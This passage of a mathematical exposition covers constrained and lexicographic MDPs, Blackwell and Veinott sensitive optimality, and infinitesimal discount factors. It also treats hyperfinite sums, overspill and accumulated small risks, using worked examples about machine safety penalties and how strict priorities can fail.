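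Both effects appear in a model with one decision. The risky action gives an expected reward of 10 with a 0.2 chance of disaster, and the safe action gives a reward of 1 with no risk. If the chance of disaster is limited to 0.1, an agent that starts at the decision should take the risky action half of the time, for an expected reward of 5.5. Suppose instead that a fair coin is flipped first. On heads the agent faces the decision, and on tails the process ends with no reward and no disaster. The agent should then always take the risky action, because its overall risk is ½ · 0.2 = 0.1. The best choice at the decision therefore depends on the chance that the coin could have landed tails, even though it landed heads. A lexicographic agent takes the safe action in both cases.

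Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the contrast to the independence axiom. Constrained preferences violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic preferences violate only continuity. In the coin example, the constrained agent violates independence because it prefers the safe action to the risky one when those are its only options, but prefers the risky one when each is mixed with the same chance of getting nothing. Independence explains why the rest of a plan can be judged from the current state alone. It doesn't guarantee that a best plan exists, since the agent that waits before going to its goal also satisfies independence.

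The constrained and lexicographic approaches coincide if the designer sets the limit on risk to the lowest achievable level. Miura and colleagues use this to solve lexicographic problems as a series of constrained ones, taking each limit from the previous solution. If the limit is below the lowest achievable level, no policy is permissible, though the lexicographic rule still selects the least risky one. A limit above that level amounts to slack, and the best policy may again have to randomise.

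## Discount factors infinitely close to one

Lexicographic comparisons also arise when the rewards are ordinary real numbers but the discount factor γ is infinitely close to 1. An agent that should care about the distant future needs a γ close to 1, but it is often unclear how close. In 1962 David Blackwell avoided this question by looking for policies that are optimal for every γ close enough to 1. These are also the policies that are optimal when δ = 1 − γ is a positive infinitesimal, so researchers have worked with infinitesimals in value functions since the 1960s, mostly under other names.

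### Gain and bias

A reward of 1 per step is worth 1/δ, which is infinite if δ is infinitesimal. To see what other values look like, take a stationary policy with reward vector r and transition matrix P. Its value satisfies

V = r + (1 − δ)PV.

Elimination gives each entry of V as a ratio of polynomials in δ, which has a Laurent series. If R is the size of the largest reward and m the size of the largest entry of V, then m ≤ R + (1 − δ)m, so m ≤ R/δ. The series therefore has no power below 1/δ:

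V = g/δ + h + δh₁ + δ²h₂ + …

Substituting this into the equation for V and comparing coefficients gives

g = Pg
g + h = r + Ph
h₁ = Ph₁ − Ph,

and so on. By the first two equations, the expected reward over n steps without discounting is ng + h − Pⁿh. Dividing by n shows that g is the average reward per step, also called the gain. The vector h is the bias, which measures the lasting advantage of starting in one state instead of another. The second equation still holds if we add the same constant to every entry of h, but the third fixes the constant by making the long-run average of h zero.

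For the machine from the introduction, run always fast with a breakdown probability of 1/2, a running machine is worth

4/(δ(3 − δ)) = 4/(3δ) + 4/9 + 4δ/27 + …,

which is 3.2 at δ = 1/2, as before. A broken machine is worth 4/(3δ) − 8/9 − …. Both have a gain of 4/3. The biases differ by 4/3 because a repair delays everything by one shift, and an average shift produces 4/3. The machine runs two thirds of the time, so the average bias is ⅔ · 4/9 − ⅓ · 8/9 = 0.

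Much of the literature uses the interest rate ρ = δ/γ instead of δ. Since 1/δ = 1/ρ + 1, the value becomes g/ρ + (g + h) + …, so the constant term is g + h instead of the bias h. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026), Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues discount the first reward too, which multiplies every value by γ and makes the constant term h again. Because γ is positive, this doesn't change which of two policies is better.

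### A head start against a higher average

Suppose policy A earns 10 at once and then 1 per step, while policy B earns 1.01 per step from the beginning. Their values are

A: 10 + (1 − δ)/δ = 1/δ + 9
B: 1.01/δ.

B is better when 0.01/δ > 9, which means δ < 1/900. An agent with γ = 0.99 should choose A, and one with γ = 0.999 should choose B. If δ is infinitesimal, B is better, and would be even if A's first payment were a million. The bias then matters only if the gains are equal. If B earned exactly 1 per step, A would be better by its bias of 9.

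This is the lexicographic order applied to the coefficients. Multiplying a value by δ gives g + hδ + h₁δ² + …, so the gain g is at level 1 and the bias h is at level 2. Both levels come from the same stream of rewards, so the designer has not ranked any objectives.

### Blackwell's theorem

A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some γ₀ < 1, it is optimal for every γ between γ₀ and 1. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy. The theorem also follows from the earlier result that policy iteration works over any ordered field.

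Over the field of ratios of polynomials in δ, ordered so that δ is a positive infinitesimal, policy iteration finds a stationary policy that is at least as good as every other. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, use the fact that a ratio is positive in this order exactly when it is positive for all small enough positive real δ. Each comparison between the chosen policy and another therefore holds for all positive real δ below some bound. Because there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies and states, the smallest of these bounds works for every comparison with a deterministic stationary policy.

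*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the known result that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, with one stationary policy optimal throughout each. Hordijk and colleagues compute these intervals for a three-state taxicab problem from Ronald Howard's 1960 textbook, with two actions in each state. Action 1 has the higher immediate reward in every state, so it is optimal everywhere when the discount factor γ is small. As γ increases, the optimal action changes to action 2 at about 0.14 in state 2, 0.52 in state 3 and 0.79 in state 1. Beyond that, action 2 is optimal in every state, so the policy that always takes it is Blackwell optimal. Its average reward is about 13.3 per step, compared with 9.2 for always taking action 1.

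The proof requires the values to be rational functions of the discount factor. *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) explains that this requirement fails for an agent that also cares about the riskiness of its total reward, and that the agent's optimal discounted policies may all depend on time. The 2026 paper extends Blackwell's idea to these agents using a different method.

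Infinitely many states can also break the expansion. A chain with the rewards 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16, …, where the kth reward after the first is the binomial coefficient C(2k, k) divided by 4^k, has the value

1 + γ/2 + 3γ²/8 + … = 1/√(1 − γ) = 1/√δ.

This is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of 1/δ, so it is neither a gain nor a bias. *Sensitive Optimality Criteria in Countable State Dynamic Programming* derives the Laurent expansion for countably many states under an extra condition on the model.

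### Veinott's ladder

In 1969 Arthur Veinott introduced a series of criteria between average reward and Blackwell optimality. For d = −1, 0, 1, 2, …, a policy π* is d-sensitive optimal if, for every state and every other policy π,

lim inf (1 − γ)^(−d) (V^π* − V^π) ≥ 0 as γ → 1.

Equivalently, π* maximises the coefficients of 1/δ, 1, δ, …, δ^d in lexicographic order. This is average-reward optimality when d = −1 and bias optimality when d = 0. The table compares pairs of reward streams whose coefficients first differ at successive values of d.

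| d | Better stream | Worse stream | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, … | 10, 1, 1, … | 0.01/δ − 9 |
| 0 | 10, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, … | 9 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, … | δ |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 0, … | δ² |

A Blackwell optimal policy meets all of these criteria. Conversely, Allamigeon and colleagues recall that in a model with n states, a policy that meets the criteria up to d = n − 2 is Blackwell optimal. An example with four states shows that a smaller d is not always enough. Suppose the agent can either stop with reward 0 or follow a path with rewards 1, −2 and 1, after which the process ends. The path is worth 1 − 2γ + γ² = δ², so the criteria rule out stopping only once d reaches 2. Longer paths whose rewards are binomial coefficients with alternating signs are worth δ³, δ⁴ and so on, but these rewards soon become very large. For deterministic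 transitions and integer rewards of absolute value at most W, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that a d of the order of √(n(1 + log W)) is enough.

The level-by-level procedure of the previous section does not carry over directly, because the real part of γ is 1 and level 1 therefore has no discounting. The level-1 equation g(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′) holds for any constant g, even one far above every reward, so determining the gain also requires the level-2 equation, which contains the rewards.

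### Why value iteration stalls

Let γ = 1 − δ, where δ is a positive infinitesimal. For any ordinary n, γⁿ is at least 1 − nδ, so it is infinitely close to 1. If rewards are at most R, value iteration starting from zero can't produce a value above nR in n rounds, but a policy with a positive gain has infinite value. When such a policy exists, the error is still infinite after a billion rounds and has shrunk by only an infinitesimal fraction.

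The agent may still choose correctly, even though its value estimates are badly wrong. In the comparison of A with B, the totals over n steps are infinitely close to n + 9 and 1.01n respectively, so value iteration correctly prefers B from the 901st round onwards.

In other cases the choice never settles. Suppose the agent can collect 3/4 and stop, or enter a loop that pays 1 and −1 alternately, beginning one step later. The loop is worth 1/(1 + γ) at its entrance, which is infinitely close to 1/2, so the agent should stop. Value iteration starting from zero gives the loop values infinitely close to 1, 0, 1, 0, … and so makes the wrong choice every second round. With a real discount factor, these errors eventually end. The last estimate high enough to make the agent choose the loop is the 67th at γ = 0.99 and the 691st at γ = 0.999. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion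 to 1/δ, so an infinitesimal δ requires a hyperfinite horizon.

Policy iteration has no such trouble. For the machine, always slow gives a running machine the value 1/δ and a broken one 1/δ − 1. The bracket for one fast shift is

2 + (1 − δ)(1/δ − ½) = 1/δ + ½ + δ/2,

which is higher than 1/δ, so the operator switches to fast. A second evaluation finds nothing to improve, and the procedure stops.

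Using the fast shift once adds only about 1/2 to the value, but using it always raises the gain from 1 to 4/3, because the machine returns to the running state in two thirds of all steps and 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3. An advantage at one level of the bracket can therefore become an advantage one level higher in the value. This is why the test that Allamigeon and colleagues prove for d-sensitive optimality requires checking the brackets up to the coefficient of δ^(d+1), though only for policy changes in one state at a time.

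### The simplex method over rational functions

For a fixed discount factor, the optimal value function is the smallest w that satisfies

w(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) for all s and a.

This is a linear program, which the simplex method solves by moving from one corner of a feasible region to the next. In the dual form, the corners correspond to the deterministic stationary policies, and each move, or pivot, changes the action in one state.

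The simplex method needs only field operations and comparisons. Hordijk and colleagues credit Charnes and Cooper with noticing in 1961 that it works in non-Archimedean fields, and cite Jeroslow's 1973 paper for linear programs whose coefficients are rational functions of one parameter. They apply it to MDPs by filling the simplex table with polynomials in ρ over a common denominator. The method stops for the same reason as policy iteration, and the final policy is Blackwell optimal. Jeroslow also published a version of policy iteration with rational functions in 1972, which Hordijk and colleagues regard as equivalent to their method.

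They obtained the taxicab segments with a variant that starts at γ = 0, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. The variant then locates the roots of polynomials to find the interest rate at which the current policy stops being optimal, and pivots there.

Exact arithmetic makes each pivot slow. With N states and A state–action pairs, one pivot takes on the order of AN³ operations. The table for another of Howard's examples, about when to replace a car, has 32,000 entries, each a polynomial of degree 40. Hordijk and colleagues thought a mainframe of the time could probably handle this, but recommended methods that exploit the problem's structure. They also mention a 1984 dissertation by Holzbaur on decision problems over ordered fields in general.

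### Rewards that depend on the interest rate

So far the rewards have been real and only the discount factor has contained an infinitesimal. Leasing is a simple case where both contain one. A firm can buy a machine for c now or pay a fee of δc, the interest on the price, at every step. The fees are worth δc/δ = c in total, the same as the purchase price. If the fee were δc + δ², the lease would cost c + δ, and buying would be infinitesimally better. If the fee is an infinitesimal ε chosen separately from δ, the total is ε/δ.

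Huang and Veinott (1995), in *Markov Branching Decision Chains with Interest-Rate-Dependent Rewards*, allow rewards to be any functions of the interest rate ρ that are analytic at zero, meaning they have a convergent power series there. They prove that some stationary policy is still optimal for all small enough positive interest rates. They also extend Miller and Veinott's policy-improvement method to find, in finite time, a policy that is optimal up to any chosen level. If the rewards are rational functions of ρ, the method finds a policy that is optimal at every level.

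The restriction to rational functions lets an algorithm stop comparing coefficients after a known number of them. Suppose the difference between two values is a ratio of polynomials whose numerator has degree at most m. If the first m + 1 coefficients of its series expansion are zero, starting from the lowest power that could occur, then the difference is zero. For general power series, no fixed number of coefficients is enough, because two values may agree in the first thousand and differ in the next.

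### How close to one is close enough?

An agent can avoid infinitesimals by using a real γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. They prove that every finite MDP has such a threshold below 1.

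The word "every" makes this stronger than Blackwell's original definition. Suppose the agent can stop and receive nothing, or take a path that gives rewards of 1, −4 and 4. The path's value is (1 − 2γ)², which is never negative, so taking it is optimal for every γ. But at γ = 1/2 stopping is equally good, and a program might return the policy of stopping. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 1/2, even though the Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for all discount factors.

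No single γ works for all MDPs, even very small ones. If B earns 1 + η per step instead of 1.01, it beats A only when δ < η/9, and η can be as small as we like. Bounds on the threshold therefore assume data of limited precision. Allamigeon and colleagues take n states, integer rewards of size at most W, and transition probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/M. They prove that the threshold interest rate is at least

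1 / (4W M^(n−1) C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)),

so every smaller positive rate is safe. This also holds for two-player games in which only one player acts in each state.

The proof turns each comparison between two policies into a polynomial in δ with integer coefficients. In the example with A and B, multiplying 0.01/δ − 9 by 100δ gives 1 − 900δ. The ranking of the two policies can change only at a root of this polynomial. By Cauchy's bound, if no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, there is no positive root below 1/(2H), because the first nonzero coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value and the later terms are too small to cancel it. Here the bound is 1/1800, and the actual root is 1/900. Allamigeon and colleagues improve on earlier results by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which lowers the degree of the polynomials from 2n − 1 to n − 1 and makes their coefficients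 smaller.

Their bound is tiny, but some actual problems also have tiny thresholds. One of their constructions is a ten-state lottery. At each attempt the agent can do nothing or buy a ticket, which gives a reward of −1. The ticket wins only if it survives nine rounds, each with probability 1/10. A win gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, and a loss returns the agent to the start. Buying is worthwhile only if γ⁹/(10⁹δ) > 1, so δ must be below roughly 10⁻⁹. With a larger δ, the agent earns nothing for ever when it could eventually earn 1 per step. The general bound for ten states with M = 10 and W = 1 is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. With twenty states, the lottery requires δ below about 10⁻¹⁹, and standard double-precision arithmetic would round γ to 1.

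Deterministic problems are easier. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result by Zwick and Paterson that δ below 1/(8Wn³) is enough for an optimal average reward. With ten states and W = 1, this threshold is 1/8000. Blackwell optimality may still need a much smaller δ. For fixed W, 1/ρ grows like exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) in the worst known deterministic cases, and the best upper bound has the form exp(c√n log n).

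These thresholds affect computing time because, as Allamigeon and colleagues note, the known methods for discounted games slow down in proportion to 1/δ, and some that learn an unknown game in proportion to 1/δ³. They describe finding Blackwell optimal policies for games in polynomial time as an open problem. With a single decision-maker, their bound implies that a safe γ can be written with a number of digits polynomial in the size of the problem, and linear programming then finds an optimal policy for that γ in polynomial time. O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017) treat the single-agent problem directly in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Strong and n-Present-Value Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Chains*.

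*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to make language models reason more briefly. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if a checker accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. If T is the number of steps and p the probability of a correct answer, the expected discounted reward is

E[γ^(T−1); correct] = p − δ E[T − 1; correct] + …,

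where "; correct" means that only correct answers count. With an infinitesimal δ, accuracy comes first and length decides between equally accurate policies. The paper proves a theorem of this kind for tasks with a maximum length, and it guarantees that a Blackwell optimal policy exists if the model chooses from a finite set of policies.

With a real δ, accuracy takes priority only approximately. Suppose one policy is right 90 percent of the time and always takes 1,000 steps, while another is right 89 percent of the time and always takes 500. The more accurate policy is preferred only if γ⁵⁰⁰ > 0.89/0.90, which requires δ to be below about 1/45,000. At γ = 0.9999, training would favour the shorter, less accurate answers.

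## Adding up infinitesimal penalties over long horizons

When the discount factor is infinitely close to 1, rewards or penalties that are negligible at each step can add up to a total that matters. Leasing a machine for infinitesimal fees can then cost as much as buying it. The same accumulation can undo a designer's ranking of objectives.

Suppose a robot drips oil at every step and the designer assigns a penalty of ε per drip. After N steps, where N is an ordinary whole number, the total is Nε, which is still infinitesimal: ε is less than 1/(nN) for every ordinary n, so Nε is less than 1/n. A trillion drips therefore matter less than a single penalty of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The total can reach ordinary size only if the number of steps is infinite.

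### Hyperfinite sums

The hyperreals contain infinite whole numbers, and a sum with that many terms can still be defined. As before, let ε = ⟨1/j⟩, and let the sequence of ordinary horizons H₁, H₂, H₃, … represent the hyperfinite horizon H. For each j, adding up H_j penalties of 1/j gives H_j/j, so H penalties of ε add up to the hyperreal ⟨H_j/j⟩ = Hε.

| Horizon H | Total for each j | Total Hε |
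|---|---|---|
| √j, rounded down | about 1/√j | infinitesimal |
| 3j | 3 | 3 |
| j² | j | infinite |

All three horizons are infinite, but the total depends on how H compares with 1/ε. It is infinitesimal if H is infinitely smaller than 1/ε, of ordinary size if H is an ordinary multiple of 1/ε, and infinite if H is infinitely larger.

The penalties may also vary from step to step, as long as the list of penalties is internal, meaning it comes from a sequence of ordinary finite lists. Cutland (1983), in *Nonstandard Measure Theory and Its Applications*, explains that hyperfinite sets then behave formally like finite ones. For example, they have a sum and a largest member.

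Penalties that become rarer over time take much longer to add up. If the robot drips only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it drips about √H times in H steps, so the total reaches 1 only when H is about 1/ε². *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) calls an infinite number such as √H a "lesser infinity" because it is smaller than any positive real multiple of H. If the robot drips at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it drips only about log₂ H times. With the real number 10⁻⁶ in place of ε, the total reaches 1 after a million steps if the robot drips at every step, after 10¹² steps if it drips at the square numbers, and after 2^999,999 steps if the gaps keep doubling.

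### Overspill

If each step adds an infinitesimal penalty ε, the total is about 1 after 1/ε steps. There is no first step at which the total stops being infinitesimal, because if nε is infinitesimal, so are (n + 1)ε and 2nε. Induction in the hyperreals applies only to internal sets, so it can't be used here to prove that the total is always infinitesimal. The set of n for which nε is infinitesimal is not internal.

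The overspill principle relies on this. If an internal set of whole numbers contains every ordinary whole number, then it also contains all whole numbers up to some infinite H. If no infinite number is missing from the set, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, Cutland's proof takes the smallest missing number, which exists because every non-empty set of ordinary whole numbers has a smallest member, and this property transfers to internal sets. The missing number cannot be ordinary, so it is infinite. The number just before it is also infinite, and the set contains everything up to it.

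To apply overspill to a penalty of ε per step, consider the set of all positive integers n with nε ≤ 1/n. This set is internal because its condition uses only arithmetic and comparison. It contains every ordinary n, since nε is then infinitesimal and 1/n is not. By overspill, it also contains every n up to some infinite H. The total penalty over H steps is therefore at most 1/H, which is infinitesimal.

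Here we can find H directly, because nε ≤ 1/n whenever n is at most 1/√ε. The same argument also works when the totals have no simple formula. If an internal sequence of totals is infinitesimal at every ordinary step, it stays infinitesimal up to some infinite step. Cutland calls this Robinson's sequential lemma. A designer who has checked that the total penalty is negligible at every ordinary horizon therefore knows that it stays negligible up to some infinite horizon, though the lemma does not give a value for that horizon.

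### An endless sequence without discounting

An agent that runs forever takes infinitely many steps, each numbered by a finite integer. If each step adds a penalty of ε, the undiscounted running totals are ε, 2ε, 3ε, …, which have no least upper bound, so no number can serve as the total. The hyperfinite sum avoids this problem only by stopping at a specific infinite-numbered step.

Ord proposes defining an infinite sum as the hyperfinite sum up to a standard stopping point, ω = ⟨1, 2, 3, …⟩, so that 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. With ε = ⟨1/j⟩, the endless series of penalties then totals εω = 1. But a sum up to ω/2, rounded down if necessary, would also include every ordinary step, and it totals about 1/2. Ord calls this problem "spillover" and acknowledges that there is no principled reason yet for choosing ω. Any infinite stopping point includes steps that the agent never takes, and there is always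 a smaller infinite stopping point.

For real-valued rewards, many comparisons between policies do not depend on where the sum stops. The overtaking criterion ranks one stream of rewards above another if the first stream's running total is larger from some step onwards. Ord shows that this happens exactly when the first stream's hyperreal sum is larger for every choice of the ultrafilter used to construct the hyperreals.

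The agreement breaks down when the rewards themselves contain infinitesimals. For example, an agent can pay 1 now to stop the drips or let them continue for ever. After any finite number of steps, the total penalty for the drips is still infinitesimal, so the overtaking criterion favours letting them continue. A sum up to ω makes the two options equal, and a sum up to 2ω makes the repair better. Ord notes that his method, which sums real-valued functions, does not directly apply to functions whose values are already non-real.

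### The ratio of the penalty to the discount

With discounting, the total no longer needs an arbitrary stopping point. If V is the total penalty, then V = ε + (1 − δ)V, so V = ε/δ. The total therefore falls into one of three regimes:

- If δ is infinitely larger than ε, as it is for every real δ, the total is infinitesimal.
- If ε/δ is finite but not infinitesimal, the total is of ordinary size.
- If δ is infinitely smaller than ε, the total is infinite.

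So 1/δ acts as an effective horizon. If the process also stops after H steps, the total is

(ε/δ) (1 − (1 − δ)^H).

The total penalty is approximately Hε when Hδ is infinitesimal, because discounting barely reduces any of the penalties, and approximately ε/δ when Hδ is infinite, because steps after H would add almost nothing. The total therefore reaches ordinary size only if H and 1/δ are both at least comparable with 1/ε.

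The table replaces ε with the real number 10⁻⁶. The last column compares the whole stream with a single reward or penalty of 1 at the first step.

| δ | Total ε/δ | Steps until half the total has accrued | Which counts for more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | about 693 | the single 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 693,000 | equal |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1000 | about 693 million | the stream |

### When the safety penalty is infinitesimal

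Suppose output is at level 1 and each drip has a penalty of ε. The robot can stop the drips permanently by giving up one unit of output for a repair. The repair is worthwhile only if ε/δ exceeds 1, which means the effective horizon 1/δ must be longer than 1/ε. No real discount factor below 1 gives a horizon that long, so the robot never makes the repair and the penalty only breaks ties.

A longer horizon does not make an infinitesimal penalty outweigh the benefit of unsafe behaviour if that benefit also recurs at every step. In the machine example from the introduction, with a breakdown probability of 1/2, always running fast shifts yields on average 1/3 of a unit more output per step than always running slow shifts, but also causes 1/3 of an injury per step. If each injury carries a penalty of ε, the fast policy gains (1 − ε)/3 per step. Over a longer run, the extra output and the injuries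 grow in proportion, so the total penalty never exceeds the gain in output. An infinitesimal safety penalty can accumulate enough to justify a one-off precaution, but not one that reduces output by a fixed amount at every step.

### When the task reward is infinitesimal

With the intended encoding, an injury costs 1 and a unit of output earns ε. This protects workers on the same machine at every horizon, because the fast policy now changes the total by (ε − 1)/3 per step, which is negative. But suppose that the operator can remove a safety barrier, which injures one worker immediately and raises output by one unit at every step from then on, with no further injuries. Removing it is worth

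−1 + ε/δ.

This is negative if δ is real, but positive if δ is less than ε. Over an undiscounted hyperfinite horizon H, the operator removes the barrier whenever H exceeds 1/ε. So strict priority can fail when a single harm brings a lasting benefit.

Some horizon always has this effect because, by transfer, the hyperreals have the Archimedean property if the multiple may be hyperfinite, though they lack it if only ordinary whole-number multiples count. Any positive task reward, however small, can therefore outweigh any fixed penalty after enough steps.

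The same reasoning applies to Alexander's example with two buttons. The red button gives a reward of 1 per press, and the blue button gives an infinite reward after waits that keep doubling. In a hyperfinite run, an infinite reward of 1/ε fails in the same way as the finite substitute he rejected, because once the next blue reward is more than 1/ε presses away, pressing red yields more during the wait. This does not refute his example, since his agent makes only ordinary finite numbers of presses, but it means that an infinite reward cannot guarantee priority over every infinite horizon.

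### Choosing ε after δ

A designer who wants an infinitesimal δ can try to restore priority by making ε much smaller. If ε = δ², the whole stream of task rewards is worth only δ, which cannot outweigh a single injury. But δ² is not small enough for every comparison, because two policies may differ at level 1 by an infinitesimal amount.

For example, suppose one plan injures a worker now and then a second plan would cause the same injury one step later. With discounting, the delay is worth 1 − (1 − δ) = δ at level 1. If only the earlier injury brings two units of output per step, starting at once, then it has the value

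−1 + 2ε/δ = −1 + 2δ,

compared with −1 + δ for the later injury. The agent chooses the earlier injury, although strict priority for discounted harm would require the later one.

Setting ε = δ³ fixes this example, but other patterns of harm can differ by only δ², δ³ or less. In a finite model with n states, real transition probabilities and real rewards at each level, ε = δⁿ is enough. Allamigeon and colleagues' result on Blackwell optimality implies that if a policy is not Blackwell optimal at level 1, its level-1 value in some state is below the optimum by an amount of order δ^(n−2) or larger. The level-2 rewards contribute at most a real multiple of ε/δ = δ^(n−1), which is infinitely smaller, so they cannot make up the difference.

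If the number of states is unknown, no fixed power of δ is safe for every model. The hyperreals contain positive numbers smaller than all these powers, such as e^(−1/δ), but the Levi-Civita field built from δ contains none, because each of its positive elements has a leading term cδ^q and is therefore larger than δ^(q+1).

### Why vectors never cross levels

Lexicographic vectors keep their priorities without any choice of ε. One injury followed by n units of output gives

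(−1, 0) + n · (0, 1) = (−1, n),

which is less than (0, 0) for every ordinary or hyperfinite n. Level-2 rewards can only change the second entry of the sum, and the comparison never reaches that entry. With field-valued rewards, by contrast, −1 + nε becomes positive once n exceeds 1/ε.

However, vectors with real entries don't handle endless undiscounted sums well. If one policy produces one unit of output per step and another produces two, both have an infinite level-2 total, so the usual sum cannot rank them. The consequences are worse when level-1 totals diverge. Suppose one policy causes one injury per step, and another causes two but produces more output. If the agent records both level-1 totals as −∞ and treats them as tied, it chooses the policy with more injuries.

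Per-step averages would identify the safer policy in this case, but they cannot distinguish the streams 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 1, 1, …. Ord's sums give ω for the first and ω − 1 for the second. A designer could use such a sum for each entry of a vector, which would keep the levels separate and still record finite differences within each level.

Some pairs of streams remain difficult to rank. The running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … differ by 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the comparison depends on the ultrafilter. According to Ord, theorems by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey show that a ranking must either be incomplete or rely on the axiom of choice if improving one step always makes a stream better and rearranging finitely many steps makes no difference. Discounting with an infinitesimal δ ranks this pair by giving up the rearrangement condition. It favours the stream that starts with 1, by 1/(2 − δ),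 which is infinitely close to 1/2.

A designer could also discount each level at a different rate, though the best policy may then have to change over time.

### Accumulated small risks

Infinitesimal probabilities accumulate in a similar way, except that the chance of a failure cannot exceed 1. Suppose a machine fails with probability ε at each step, independently of earlier steps, and let H be c/ε rounded down, where c is a positive real number. The probability that it survives all H steps is (1 − ε)^H. Taking logarithms,

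H log(1 − ε) = −Hε − Hε²/2 − …

The first term is infinitely close to −c, and the rest add up to an infinitesimal. So the machine survives with probability infinitely close to e^(−c), and fails with probability infinitely close to 1 − e^(−c). For c = 1, the probability of failure is about 0.632. In the finite case, it is 0.651 for a risk of 1/10 per step over 10 steps, and 0.634 for a risk of 1/100 per step over 100 steps.

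If each failure is repaired at once, the expected number of failures is Hε, or approximately c, and can be any size. In that case Cutland describes the complete distribution. He divides time into infinitesimal intervals of length Δt and lets an event occur in each with probability λΔt. The transferred binomial formula shows that k events occur during a time u with a probability infinitely close to

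(λu)^k e^(−λu) / k!.

If each step has a failure probability of ε, the number of failures over 1/ε steps follows a Poisson distribution, with a probability of about 0.368 for no failures, 0.368 for exactly one and 0.264 for two or more.

The calculation produces hyperreal probabilities on a hyperfinite set of possible histories. In *Conversion from nonstandard to standard measure spaces and applications in probability theory*, Loeb (1975) showed how to convert such probabilities into an ordinary measure by rounding each to the nearest real number and extending the result to a larger collection of events. His applications include coin tossing and Poisson processes.

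Rounding each step's risk to the nearest real number before adding gives the wrong total, because each risk rounds to 0 and any number of zeros add up to 0. If we add first and round afterwards, the risk over 1/ε steps is about 0.632. The same problem arises in a lottery with H equally likely tickets, where each ticket wins with the infinitesimal probability 1/H but some ticket always wins. *Ultralarge and infinite lotteries* (2012) uses nonstandard analysis to solve such "adding problems" for large finite lotteries as well as infinite ones.

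Random gains and losses accumulate more slowly than penalties. Cutland presents Robert Anderson's construction of Brownian motion, a mathematical model of continuous random movement, from a walk that moves up or down by √Δt in each interval of length Δt. The steps have to be this large because the variances of independent steps add, so after 1/Δt steps the total variance is (1/Δt) · Δt = 1. If an agent gains or loses ε at random at each step, its total after H steps is typically about ε√H, which reaches ordinary size only when H is about 1/ε². With ε = 10⁻⁶, a million penalties add up to 1, while a million random gains and losses typically add up to about 0.001.

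Discounting limits the cost of a failure that can happen only once. If the failure has a penalty of 1 and ends the process, the expected discounted penalty V satisfies V = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − δ)V, so

V = ε / (ε + δ − εδ).

With ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.001 for δ = 10⁻³, 0.5 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and 0.999 for δ = 10⁻⁹. The ratio ε/δ again determines whether the risk matters, but the penalty levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit.

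Accumulated risk also bears on whether absolute priorities make sense. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with such priorities are in danger of becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is uncertain whether the overriding reason applies. The last two problems can arise when a designer chooses which risks an agent should ignore. If the agent ignores any risk below one in 100,000 per step, it may take a risk of one in a million at every step, and after a million steps disaster is more likely than not. If it ignores no risk, it must give up any amount of output to reduce the risk by one in a million. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that theories with absolute priorities can still guide risky decisions satisfactorily. At a minimum, such a theory would have to apply any threshold to the risk of a whole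 plan, because a threshold for single steps permits unlimited total risk.

### What a hyperfinite horizon models

Mathematicians already use processes with hyperfinite horizons. *Mixing Times and Hitting Times for General Markov Processes* (2018) defines a hyperfinite Markov process in the same way as a finite one, with a hyperfinite set of states, a time line and internal transition probabilities. The hyperfinite process inherits many properties of finite processes. In *Nonstandard Representation of the Dirichlet Form* (2020), the time line contains all the hyperreal whole numbers, and such processes represent general Markov processes under moderate conditions.

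Transfer also guarantees an optimal value for an MDP with a hyperfinite horizon H. In a finite problem, a planner can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each state and time. By transfer, the same calculation works for H steps. This argument does not apply to the endless undiscounted problem because it has no last step.

Hyperfinite horizons can be used to reason about finite ones without assuming that any machine runs for infinitely many steps. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses nonstandard models only to prove theorems about ordinary ones, by a method called push-down, which constructs a standard object from a nonstandard one. On this view, a hyperfinite horizon summarizes how the length of a long finite horizon scales with a small penalty. In the earlier table, Hε = 3 means that a penalty of 1/j per step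 over 3j steps totals 3 for every j.

Ord considers the similar objection that hyperreal sums are just "asymptotics in disguise". He accepts much of it and agrees that ranking streams doesn't require hyperreals, but replies that one could say the same about irrational numbers. Mathematicians could replace every statement about π with one about the areas of polygons with more and more sides, but the mathematics would be needlessly harder. He thinks having a total that is a number is similarly useful, because it can be used in further calculations.

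*Approaches to analysis with infinitesimals following Robinson, Nelson, and others* (2017) quotes Edward Nelson, who developed an alternative version of nonstandard analysis, as saying that the elementary nonstandard theory of random processes has the same scientific content as the conventional theory. He concluded that there was no need to translate it back into conventional terms. If he is right, a hyperfinite model is as legitimate as a conventional continuous one, but the two should not lead to different conclusions about actual machines.

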